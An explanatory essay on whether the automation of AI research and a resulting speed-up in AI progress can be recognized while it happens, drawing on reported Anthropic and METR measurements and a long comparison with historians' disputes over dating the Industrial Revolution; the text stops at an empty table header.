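# Can the automation of AI research be recognized while it is happening?

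## What there is to recognize

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. Until about 2023, people at AI companies did nearly all of this work themselves. By 2026, the leading companies were handing much of it to their own models, often to unreleased ones. Better models may then help build still better ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and this could speed up AI progress.

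It is less clear whether anyone could tell that such a speed-up had begun. In July 2025, CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, brought experts together to discuss the automation of AI research. They disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. CSET concluded that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because people who expect different outcomes also start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

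### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers think of ideas and choose which to test. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, which for large ones involves spreading the computation over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. By late 2026, AI did part of the work in all four stages, though much more in some than in others. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describes conditions there.

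Experiment design changed a great deal because much of it is programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Models also became good at running experiments. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally take a person two or three days.

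Progress in analysis is harder to score. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already drew charts and picked out patterns across many runs. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data, the success rate rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. In mid-2026, people at Anthropic were still better than AI systems at judging which results to trust.

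Choosing ideas remained the stage of research that depended most on people. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone on a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. But these were all moments when the researcher had made a misstep, and on 127 others where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

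Some projects joined the stages. In April 2026 Anthropic described a group of Claude agents that had worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 percent meant matching the strong model after training on correct answers. Two researchers scored 23 percent in about a week. The agents scored 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

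Systems outside the big companies cover much of the same sequence. The system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) checks its ideas against the literature, then tests them in stages, from a feasibility test to ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. In *AI for Auto-Research*, the Awesome AI Auto-Research Team (2026) puts the cost of a fully automated paper as low as $15 and warns that more automation can hide failures without removing them.

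Most of these figures come from the first half of 2026 and were old by December. In September, Anthropic stated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

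### Share, uplift and acceleration

From the fact that AI leads 26 percent of a company's research, nobody can read off how much faster the research goes, or how much faster AI improves. These are three quantities, and people often quote one as though it were another:

- The **share of tasks automated** is the fraction of research work that AI carries out. Anthropic's 26 percent is a figure of this kind, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts it forward as something the public should be able to follow.
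- **Uplift** is the factor by which AI raises the effective speed of human researchers' work. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was about 4. The company thought the true figure somewhat lower.
- **Acceleration** is the factor by which the overall pace of AI progress exceeds its earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a value of about 2 for that company.

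A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why the share automated and the gain in speed come apart. Suppose AI takes over a fraction p of a job and does that part s times faster, while the rest goes at its old speed. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − p) + p/s days, so the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large the speedup s becomes, the remaining share of the work, 1 − p, still takes as long as before. If AI makes 90 percent of the work instantaneous, the whole goes at most ten times as fast. If it makes 50 percent instantaneous, the whole goes at most twice as fast. If AI does the 90 percent ten times as fast instead of instantly, the whole goes only about 5.3 times as fast.

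A rise in the automated share from 90 to 99 percent looks small on a chart, but by the formula it raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold, which makes the share an awkward measure to watch. Anthropic has already seen a modest example of the law. Once Claude was producing far more code, human code review became the bottleneck.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but researchers can change their mix of work. When code takes less time to write, they can try three versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard and trying one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this matters from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions,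 total code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can partly replace other work. In a standard economic model that allows for this, called Cobb-Douglas, uplift equals eight raised to the power of one half, or about 2.8. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5 because some of the new code may be long-winded or barely useful. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

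Computing power limits how much uplift turns into acceleration, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI cuts the coding for an experiment from three days to an hour, but the experiment then occupies the company's machines for two weeks, the result arrives only a few days sooner. Faster researchers can submit more experiments, but these wait in a longer queue for the same machines. They can also plan smaller or better-chosen experiments, so research does speed up, but by less than the researchers do. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project: physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

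Kwa quantifies this using an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. To double research speed with the same compute, AI would have to provide a labour uplift of about 3.5. An uplift of 2.8 would multiply research speed by only about 1.8, so on these assumptions eight times as much code amounts to less than a doubling in research speed.

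Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a larger uplift is needed. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute, which faster researchers don't directly increase. To double the pace of overall progress through better methods alone, a company would have to find those methods perhaps two to three times faster. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the necessary uplift is the square of that factor, between four and nine. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. The range from 3.5 to 9 shows roughly how uncertain the conversion is.

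AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. In its review of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed this possibility. An observer who watched only for full automation could therefore overlook a large change.

### Five parts of recognition

To recognize an acceleration fully, people have to notice a change, date it, measure it, attribute it to a cause and get others to accept the finding. They can succeed at some of these and fail at others.

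Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared four measures of AI capability with straight-line trends from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. The three included the group's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into a single scale, and the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate because several differently shaped curves fitted each series well. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, a new method that people could have invented without any help from AI.

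Observers date the acceleration differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast "since roughly this summer". METR's comparison dates the start of the faster period at Anthropic to October 2025. They may be describing different things, since Amodei was writing about AI in general. More than one date can also be correct for the same change, because a company uses a new model before anyone outside sees it.

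It is difficult to attribute an acceleration to AI because other inputs grow at the same time. Kwa writes that compute is tripling every year. With the exponent of 0.45 above, this alone multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 a year. Companies also hire people and discover new methods. A measured acceleration of 2 could in principle come from any mixture of these causes.

A finding can be available for some time before people believe it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for its model Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. People can also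 accept that something happened long before they agree on the details. Historians, for example, still argue over when the Industrial Revolution began.

### Lags and indicators

Steam power, the best-known technology of that revolution, was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity and computing later did. Such technologies can take a long time to raise output, since firms have to reorganise around them. This delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on output is the implementation lag. The recognition lag is the time between a change and the moment observers can establish that it has happened. Suppose a technology arrives in year 0, first raises output in year 20, and leaves convincing evidence by year 25. The implementation lag is then 20 years and the recognition lag is five. The claim that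 the technology has changed nothing would be true in year 15 but false in year 22, even though the available statistics might look much the same.

AI research automation probably has a short implementation lag by these standards, because the companies that build the models are also their first users. That makes the recognition lag a larger share of the total delay.

How soon people recognize the automation of AI research depends partly on which indicators they watch. Leading indicators move before the change they track, coincident indicators move during it, and lagging indicators move after it. Chan and colleagues treat tests of what models can do as leading indicators of automation, since a model must be able to do a research task before it can take the task over. Records of how researchers spend their time come closer to coincident indicators. Scores on the same tests can also lag behind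 a speedup that AI has already caused, because the company has to turn the faster research into a model, then train and test it, before any score rises.

METR recommended in May 2026 that Anthropic report more leading indicators, but early evidence tends to be weaker. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how directly good test results translate into productivity, because real organisations face obstacles in putting a tool to use.

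### Why lateness matters

Some important decisions depend on recognizing that AI research is being automated. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. The company must therefore judge both the rate of progress and its cause, and a delay in either judgement delays the response. In early November 2026, the company said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's findings, Cotra thought it already had.

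In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared 113 days later, on 5 November. When progress speeds up, more of it happens during the same delay in recognition. If progress was running at twice its old pace, those 113 days held more than seven months of progress at the old speed.

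Proposed laws depend on the same thing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it to improve later models. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Someone has to recognize such a model as soon as its training ends, or the wait begins too late. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Governments usually need far longer than either period. Chan and colleagues observe that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it.

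Acting on a false alarm also has downsides. Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone mostly changes who leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Those who would face these downsides have reason to ask for solid evidence first, which takes time to collect.

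## When the Industrial Revolution began

Waiting for solid evidence does not guarantee agreement. Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution started, despite two centuries of study and statistics that nobody had at the time. World History Encyclopedia's *The First Industrial Revolution, c. 1760–1840* uses the conventional dates. But one recent estimate puts the start of productivity growth around 1600, and other measures show little change before the 1830s.

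### The name

The phrase "industrial revolution" comes from French. According to *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, writers in 1820s France contrasted Britain's *révolution industrielle* with their own *révolution politique*. The economist Adolphe Blanqui used the phrase in 1837, though Brewminate's *A History of the Industrial Revolution* credits his brother Louis-Auguste, a revolutionary. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels described "a revolution which at the same time changed the whole of civil society", but left its history to a later, fuller work. He wrote the book in German, and no English translation appeared for more than forty years.

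The Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee popularized the phrase in English. His lectures on the subject, given at the start of the 1880s, took the England of 1760 as their starting point. People had noticed the cotton mills and steam engines long before they had a name for the overall change. Counting from 1760, the name took about 60 years to appear in French and about 120 to catch on in English.

Doubts about the word are old too. In the 1920s and 1930s the historian J. H. Clapham stressed how far back the changes went and how incomplete they were. Rondo Cameron called the term a misnomer in the title of a 1982 article, which Katigbak cites in *The mythic and etymological origins of "The Industrial Revolution"*.

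### From take-off to gradual growth

In *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole were the first to apply national accounts, which add up the value of everything an economy produces, to the period. They estimated that growth accelerated from the 1780s. Their figures for the early nineteenth century, as reported in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990), show total output (GDP) growing by about 3 percent a year and industrial output by about 4 percent. These rates fit the economist Walt Rostow's idea of a "take-off", a few decades in which an economy moves into sustained growth. Deane and Cole were more cautious. They described a long, faltering climb since the late seventeenth century, and they suspected that national totals might obscure what mattered most.

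In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, at first working separately, sharply cut the estimated growth rates. One reason, Crafts (2019) explains, was that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output. For example, if money incomes rose by 1 percent a year and the index showed prices falling by 2 percent, output would appear to grow by about 3 percent a year. If prices actually fell by only 1 percent, the true growth rate would be about 2 percent.

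The other problem was in the standard index of industrial output, which Walther Hoffmann built in 1955. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) describe the problem in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*. Hoffmann had data for industries that made up only 56 percent of industrial output, and he scaled them all up proportionally to reach 100 percent. This nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the other industries. Crafts and Harley kept cotton and iron at their true weights and scaled up only the others.

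Broadberry and van Leeuwen then built a new series for every year from 1700 to 1870, using crop yields, livestock numbers, iron output and even counts of new book titles. Their growth rates for Great Britain, in percent a year, come out close to those of Crafts and Harley:

| Years | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Industry, Crafts and Harley | Industry, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | GDP per head, Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
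|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 1.22 |

Industrial growth sped up from one period to the next for more than a century. GDP growth roughly doubled after 1780, but growth per head stayed low until 1830 because the population grew almost as fast as output. These rates depend on which years one compares. Growth per head in the early nineteenth century was 0.25 percent a year if one compares 1801 with 1830, but 0.42 percent using ten-year averages. A later review of the research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), still found a gradual acceleration and no take-off.

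Estimates of growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, fell even further. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives a figure of 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830 based on the older data. Crafts first lowered this to 0.7 percent, and his later estimate with Harley was around 0.3 percent, according to Pereira (2010). Antràs and Voth checked the result in *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution*, using separate sources. When productivity rises, firms can pay more for labour, capital and land relative to the price of what they sell. Antràs and Voth tracked those payments from 1770 to 1860 and also found slow growth.

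### How an average hides a revolution

A national economy can grow slowly while part of it changes very fast. Suppose an industry produces 5 percent of national output and grows by 8 percent a year, which doubles its size every nine years. It contributes 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points to national growth. If the other 95 percent of the economy grows by 1 percent a year, the total grows by 1.35 percent, compared with 1 percent if the industry grew no faster than the rest.

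A gap of 0.35 points is easy to miss. Farming made up more than a quarter of the British economy in the eighteenth century, so a harvest 2 percent better than usual would have moved the total by more. The industry contributes more to national growth as its share of the economy rises, but national growth reaches 2 percent only after about 17 years, when the industry is already almost four times its original size. Falling prices can delay this further, since they hold down an industry's share of national income even as its output grows rapidly.

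Berg and Hudson made this kind of objection to Crafts and Harley, using wool as one example. British output of wool textiles rose by 150 percent over the eighteenth century, which could have come from expanding existing production. But Yorkshire's share of that output rose from around 20 percent to around 60 percent, so its output grew more than sevenfold while the rest of the country's grew by about a quarter. People in Leeds would have seen a revolution, even though it barely shows in the national series.

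Both descriptions of the wool industry are true, so part of this dispute is about what "revolution" should refer to. But Berg and Hudson also thought Crafts had misunderstood how the economy worked. He treated cotton as a small modern sector in a largely traditional economy, and thought it might account for half of all productivity gains in manufacturing. They replied that the modern and traditional sectors depended on each other. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills and also employed hand weavers at home, often for decades after power looms became available. Woollen artisans in West Yorkshire jointly built mills for some processes and did the rest by hand.

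They also doubted the data. The weights for each sector relied on estimates of people's occupations, and Peter Lindert, who helped produce them, warned that they could be off by as much as 60 percent even for large groups. Many of the estimates came from burial records, which rarely gave an occupation for women or children, although both were a growing part of the industrial workforce.

Later research has partly supported them. In 2014 Crafts took account of new evidence that industry already employed considerably more people by the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. Fewer workers must therefore have joined it later, and more of its later growth must have come from higher output per worker. He concluded that industrial labour productivity had grown faster than the work of the 1980s suggested, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. The finding that total output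 grew slowly still held.

### A beginning in 1600

Crafts and Harley's lower estimates of British growth after 1760 also imply that the growth began earlier. Historians know roughly how rich Britain was in the nineteenth century. If it grew more slowly to reach that level, it must have been richer in 1760, so some of the growth must have come before then.

Stephen Broadberry and other colleagues extended the series back to 1270. Income per head rose in the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, both times while the population was falling, and held roughly steady in between. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry treats the eighteenth-century breakthrough as building on these episodes.

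But people can also become richer because a plague leaves more land for each survivor. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to separate this effect from real improvements in productivity. They relied mainly on wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so wages fall as the population grows. The simplest version of their model is

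log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population.

They estimated α from the Black Death by comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. Their estimate was 0.7, meaning that a 1 percent rise in population lowers wages by about 0.7 percent. They count any lasting change in wages that population cannot explain as a change in productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, the English population halved and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had improved, the same number of people would have been earning more, which began to happen during the seventeenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by 2 percent per decade (about 0.2 percent per year) from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5 percent per decade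 (about 0.5 percent per year) between 1810 and 1860.

They are less certain of the date than their summary suggests. In the simple model, 1600 is the most likely decade for the first change, but the probability that it came before 1640 is only 59 percent, and the probability that it came before 1680 is 73 percent. They assumed a break in 1810 for the later acceleration, rather than estimating its date, and measured its size.

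The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the model. In the simplest one, productivity grew by 19 percent per decade after 1810. The figure falls to 16 percent when the model includes capital, and to 5 percent when it also allows land to become less important. Coal and steam had replaced energy that people used to get from fields and forests, and in this last version the resulting growth counts as a change in the structure of the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that one could just as well call it productivity. People who credit part of a speed-up in AI to growing compute face the same kind of choice.

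Bouscasse and colleagues also lowered their estimate of productivity growth in the first phase after 1600, from 4 percent per decade in their 2021 draft to 3 percent in their 2023 draft and 2 percent in the published article. The starting date stayed at 1600 in all three versions, so they could date the change more reliably than they could measure its size. Others have not found the same pattern. Gregory Clark calculated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and in his series it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the difference to an error in Clark's better-known 2010 series.

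### What counts as the start

The proposed dates vary largely because people are dating different things. Those who go by invention usually choose the 1760s. James Watt devised his improved steam engine in 1769, and *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) places the start of steady growth in knowledge, patents and output after 1760.

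Watt's steam engine had almost no effect on the British economy for decades. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) cites an estimate that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without it. Crafts himself calculates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1830, and 0.24 points a year between 1830 and 1860, with railways included. Water power remained cheaper for most users for a long time, and in 1800 all the steam engines in Britain had a combined capacity of only about 35,000 horsepower. Measured by steam's contribution to productivity growth, the age of steam began around 1830, some sixty years after Watt's invention.

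Dates based on individual sectors fall in between and vary by sector. The cotton industry grew explosively in the late eighteenth century, while much of the service sector changed little for decades afterwards. Broadberry and van Leeuwen find that growth in industry as a whole accelerated from about 1740 to 1840, so there is no obvious year to choose as the start.

Dating the Industrial Revolution by living standards puts its start late. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity was rising, and in some wage series they stagnated for a few more decades. Engels thought that capitalists had taken the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to population growth, which pushed wages down about as fast as productivity pushed them up. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of national income changed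 little, which also counts against Engels's explanation. Whatever the cause, a labourer in 1800 could reasonably have concluded from his wages that the new machines had not benefited him.

The date chosen affects which causes look plausible. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast traced English growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which Parliament shared power with the Crown and property became more secure. If productivity had already been rising for most of a century, those reforms may have sustained growth but cannot have started it. The Reformation, printing and overseas trade would then be better candidates.

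Observers of an AI company could similarly date the start of research automation to when a model first completed a research task, when models began to write most of the company's code, or when the company's models began to improve faster.

### Could anyone have known in 1760?

Toynbee could say that a revolution began around 1760 because he knew what came after. In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto argued that historians depend on this kind of hindsight because they rely on what he called narrative sentences. As Haddock explains in *Danto's Dialectic*, such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes what happened in Prague that year, when Protestant nobles threw Catholic officials out of a window, but it is true only because the fighting lasted until 1648. Danto imagined an Ideal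 Chronicler who records everything as it happens, and even this Chronicler could not have written that sentence in 1618.

"The Industrial Revolution began in 1760" is a sentence of the same kind. It describes the workshops and patents of the 1760s in terms of the factories and railways that followed. Other economies, such as Song China and the Dutch Republic, grew for a long time and then faltered. If Britain had also faltered in 1790, the events of 1760 would be unchanged, but historians would not call them the beginning of an industrial revolution.

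People at the time could still notice a change, date it, measure it and look for its cause, because Danto's argument only rules out knowing an event's place in a later story. Haddock points to Danto's remarks on the progressive tense. "She is writing a book" can be true today even if she never finishes it. Similarly, "spinning is moving out of cottages and into mills" could be true in 1785 whatever happened afterwards, and anyone who counted the mills could have checked it. "Cotton output has doubled in ten years" refers only to the past and present.

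*What did Danto show?* (2026) compares two ways of missing an event's significance. When an animal population splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on many generations to come. But when Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours in a Welsh valley in 1831, they missed the plain marks of a glacier because they were not thinking about glaciers. Observers of industry in 1800 faced both problems. They could not know whether growth would last, and they had no national accounts with which to measure it, though someone could in principle have started adding up national output much sooner.

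*What did Danto show?* concludes that all this has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that some explanations must wait. That is fair for historians, who lose little by waiting, but people who must act in the meantime need to know which claims they could settle now with better measurements. One such claim is "AI progress at this company is twice as fast as it was two years ago." No amount of monitoring in 2026 could establish that "the intelligence explosion began in the summer of 2026," because that is a narrative sentence.

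Some claims, such as the claim that a trend break has happened, fall in between. A trend break is a lasting change in a series' rate of growth, so claiming that one has happened implies something about future growth. Observers have to wait months or years, but not a century, before they can be confident of it. The length of the wait depends mainly on how noisy the series is.

Danto went further and denied that anyone could have such historical knowledge in advance. Haddock finds this part less convincing. One of Danto's arguments assumes that statements about the future are neither true nor false, which many philosophers reject. The other is that a belief about the future isn't knowledge if people could easily make it false. That excludes some beliefs, but not, for instance, the belief in the 1840s that Britain would keep its railways, which nobody could easily have made false. People can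 therefore have good reason to expect a change to last before they can prove that it has. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration allows for this because it also counts expected progress.

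## What people noticed during the Industrial Revolution

Between 1760 and 1850, nobody in Britain could look up how fast the economy was growing, because national accounts came much later. People did have prices, tax returns, parish registers and what they saw on their travels. They noticed a good deal from these sources but often disagreed about what it meant.

### Adam Smith's watches

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith used the pocket watch as his leading example of technical progress. He thought that a watch mechanism that cost £20 in the mid-seventeenth century might cost £1 in his own day. He ignored most of the inventions in spinning, iron and steam that now feature heavily in histories of the period. The omission is partly excusable because James Watt's first commercial engines started work in March 1776, the month the book came out.

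Kelly and Ó Gráda (2015), in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, tested Smith's claim using criminal records. Thieves often stole watches, and the owners stated their value at trials in the Old Bailey, a London court. The records give values for more than 3,200 watches stolen before 1810. After adjusting for inflation, they found that the price of a silver watch fell from around £6 in 1710 to around £2 in 1809, or by 1.3 percent a year.

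Smith's figure implies a fall of about 3 percent a year, but watches also improved. If a watch better than three-quarters of those in the 1710s would have been only average by the 1770s, the price of a watch of constant quality fell by 2 percent a year, or 87 percent in a century. The court records may understate the fall, because by the 1790s some watches were so cheap that their owners may not have bothered to prosecute. Smith probably exaggerated, though not wildly. There are too few records from before 1710 to check the first half of the period he had in mind.

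Most of the cost of a watch was labour, and real wages barely changed, so falling prices meant that watchmakers were producing more per hour. Kelly and Ó Gráda's figures put watchmakers' productivity growth at two to five times modern estimates for British industry as a whole. Smith had therefore found an industry that was improving unusually fast, and he could not have learned from it how fast the rest of the economy was improving.

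### Was the population shrinking?

While Smith was writing, educated people in Britain disagreed even about whether the population was rising or falling. Richard Price, a minister and life insurance expert, claimed by 1772 that it had fallen by nearly a quarter since the Glorious Revolution of 1688. He repeated the claim in an essay he published separately in 1780.

Price counted houses and assumed that five people lived in each, as D. O. Thomas explains in *Richard Price and the Population Controversy*. An estimate for 1690 gave 1,319,215 houses in England and Wales, and tax officials reported 952,734 in 1777. Multiplying by five gives a fall from 6.6 million people to under 4.8 million. Price also pointed out that London had fewer burials than fifty years before. He believed that luxury and city life were unhealthy and immoral, so he expected the population to be falling. When he saw new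 houses going up all over London, he concluded that rich people now wanted more room.

His critics attacked both the figures and the assumptions. The agricultural writer Arthur Young argued that the estimate for 1690 had counted families, several of which might share a building. He added that Britain's foreign trade had nearly trebled since the Revolution of 1688, which would be odd if the population were shrinking. The politician William Eden showed that the trend in London burials depended on which years one compared. Average burials were higher in the 17 years before 1778 than in the 17 years before 1690.

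In 1781 two critics produced new data. William Wales, a mathematics teacher who had sailed with Captain Cook, gathered records from 142 parishes and found that their population had grown by about 43 percent since the early 1740s. John Howlett, a clergyman, compared the tax returns with independent counts of houses in the same places. The officials had listed 17,225 houses, but the counts came to 29,261. Howlett scaled up the national total by the same ratio, which gave 1.6 million houses and nearly nine million people. He thought the number of houses in the returns had fallen because more people were evading the tax.

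Price replied that some places had certainly grown, but that this did not show that the country as a whole had. In 1783 he admitted that he might be influenced by "a desire to maintain an assertion once delivered". He asked for official registers of births, marriages and deaths, and promised to "rejoice in my own confutation" if they proved him wrong.

Few people at the time were sure who was right. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, was an exception, because he travelled constantly and could see towns and villages growing. In 1781 an anonymous author reviewed both sides in a pamphlet called *Uncertainty of the present population of this kingdom*. Thomas Malthus, who became the best-known writer on population, still thought in 1798 that Price had made the better case.

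The census of 1801 found about 9.2 million people in England and Wales, well above even Price's figure for 1690. If there had been fewer than five million in 1777, the population would have had to grow by more than 2.5 percent a year to reach that number. That is almost as fast as in the American colonies, which Price had held up as a healthy contrast to Britain.

The 1801 census could not show how the population had grown before then, so officials also asked the clergy for the number of baptisms in selected years back to 1700, as *The Drive to Measure Population Growth* explains. John Rickman, who ran the census, found 157,307 baptisms in 1700 and an average of 263,409 in the years before 1801. He assumed that the population had grown in the same proportion, which gave 5.5 million people in 1700. Price had similarly assumed that the death rate and the number of people per house stayed constant.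 Later researchers revised Rickman's figures, but all the estimates Thomas lists show the population growing by between a quarter and a half from 1700 to 1780. They put the 1780 population at 7.5 to 8 million, so Howlett was right that it had grown, but his estimate was about a million too high.

The argument over population lasted nearly thirty years because nobody had counted the people. Parliament had considered an annual count in 1753 but did not pass the bill. Some people objected to counting on religious grounds, and even William Wales thought a census unwise because it might encourage an enemy to invade. Careful people instead estimated population from other measures, whose relation to population could change. Estimates of an AI company's research speed based on how much code it produces have the same weakness.

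### The limit set by land

Even people who knew that the population and economy were growing could doubt that growth would last. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley calls the transformation largely "imperceptible to contemporaries". He relies mainly on Smith, Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, who all rejected the possibility of what people later called an industrial revolution.

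They reasoned that production requires labour, capital and land, and that only labour and capital can keep increasing. Land provided nearly everything, including food, wool, hides, fodder for horses and wood for smelting iron. Producing more wool meant grazing sheep on fields that could have grown wheat. As the economy grew, farmers would have to use poorer soil or work good soil harder, so wages and profits would eventually fall until growth stopped. Ricardo blamed "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

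Smith thought that interest rates showed how near a country was to this limit, since they fall as good investments run out. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) describes his comparison of the Dutch government, which could borrow at 2 percent, with the English government, which could borrow at 3 percent. Smith concluded that Holland was close to its "full complement of riches" and that England was approaching the same limit but was further from it. Dutch growth had already stalled.

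England escaped the limit by burning coal. Wrigley calculates that all the plants in the United Kingdom could capture at most as much energy each year as 40 million tons of coal contain, and people could use only part of that. British miners produced more than 20 million tons of coal a year in the early nineteenth century, seven times as much as all of continental Europe, and by 1913 they were producing 287 million tons a year.

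The three economists knew that England had advanced a great deal over the previous two centuries, as Wrigley notes in his chapter *The classical economists* (2016), and Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the 1821 edition of his main work. It is therefore too harsh to call them blind. They denied that such growth could continue indefinitely, and all earlier experience supported them. Output per head also grew slowly until about 1830, by which time Smith and Ricardo were dead, so national accounts would have given them little reason to change their minds.

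Smith observed that British manufacturers had settled mainly in the coal-producing counties, but he missed what this implied about the limits to growth. In the mid-nineteenth century John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of the next generation, still worried that manufacturing would be limited by the supply of land. Some people now expect shortages of data or chips to make AI progress level off, and they may be right, but the economists' mistake shows that a limit can stop applying even if it held in every earlier case.

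### Witnesses to a transformation

Other writers thought that something extraordinary was happening. Before Britain went to war with France in 1793, a writer named Combe had described a revolution in the whole of Great Britain, according to the Open University. The poet William Wordsworth gave much of one book of *The Excursion* (1814) to the rise of manufacturing, and Jeremy Davies took the title of a collection of essays from its phrase "An inventive Age". Seven better-known witnesses wrote between 1814 and 1845:

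| Witness | What they relied on | When the change began | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
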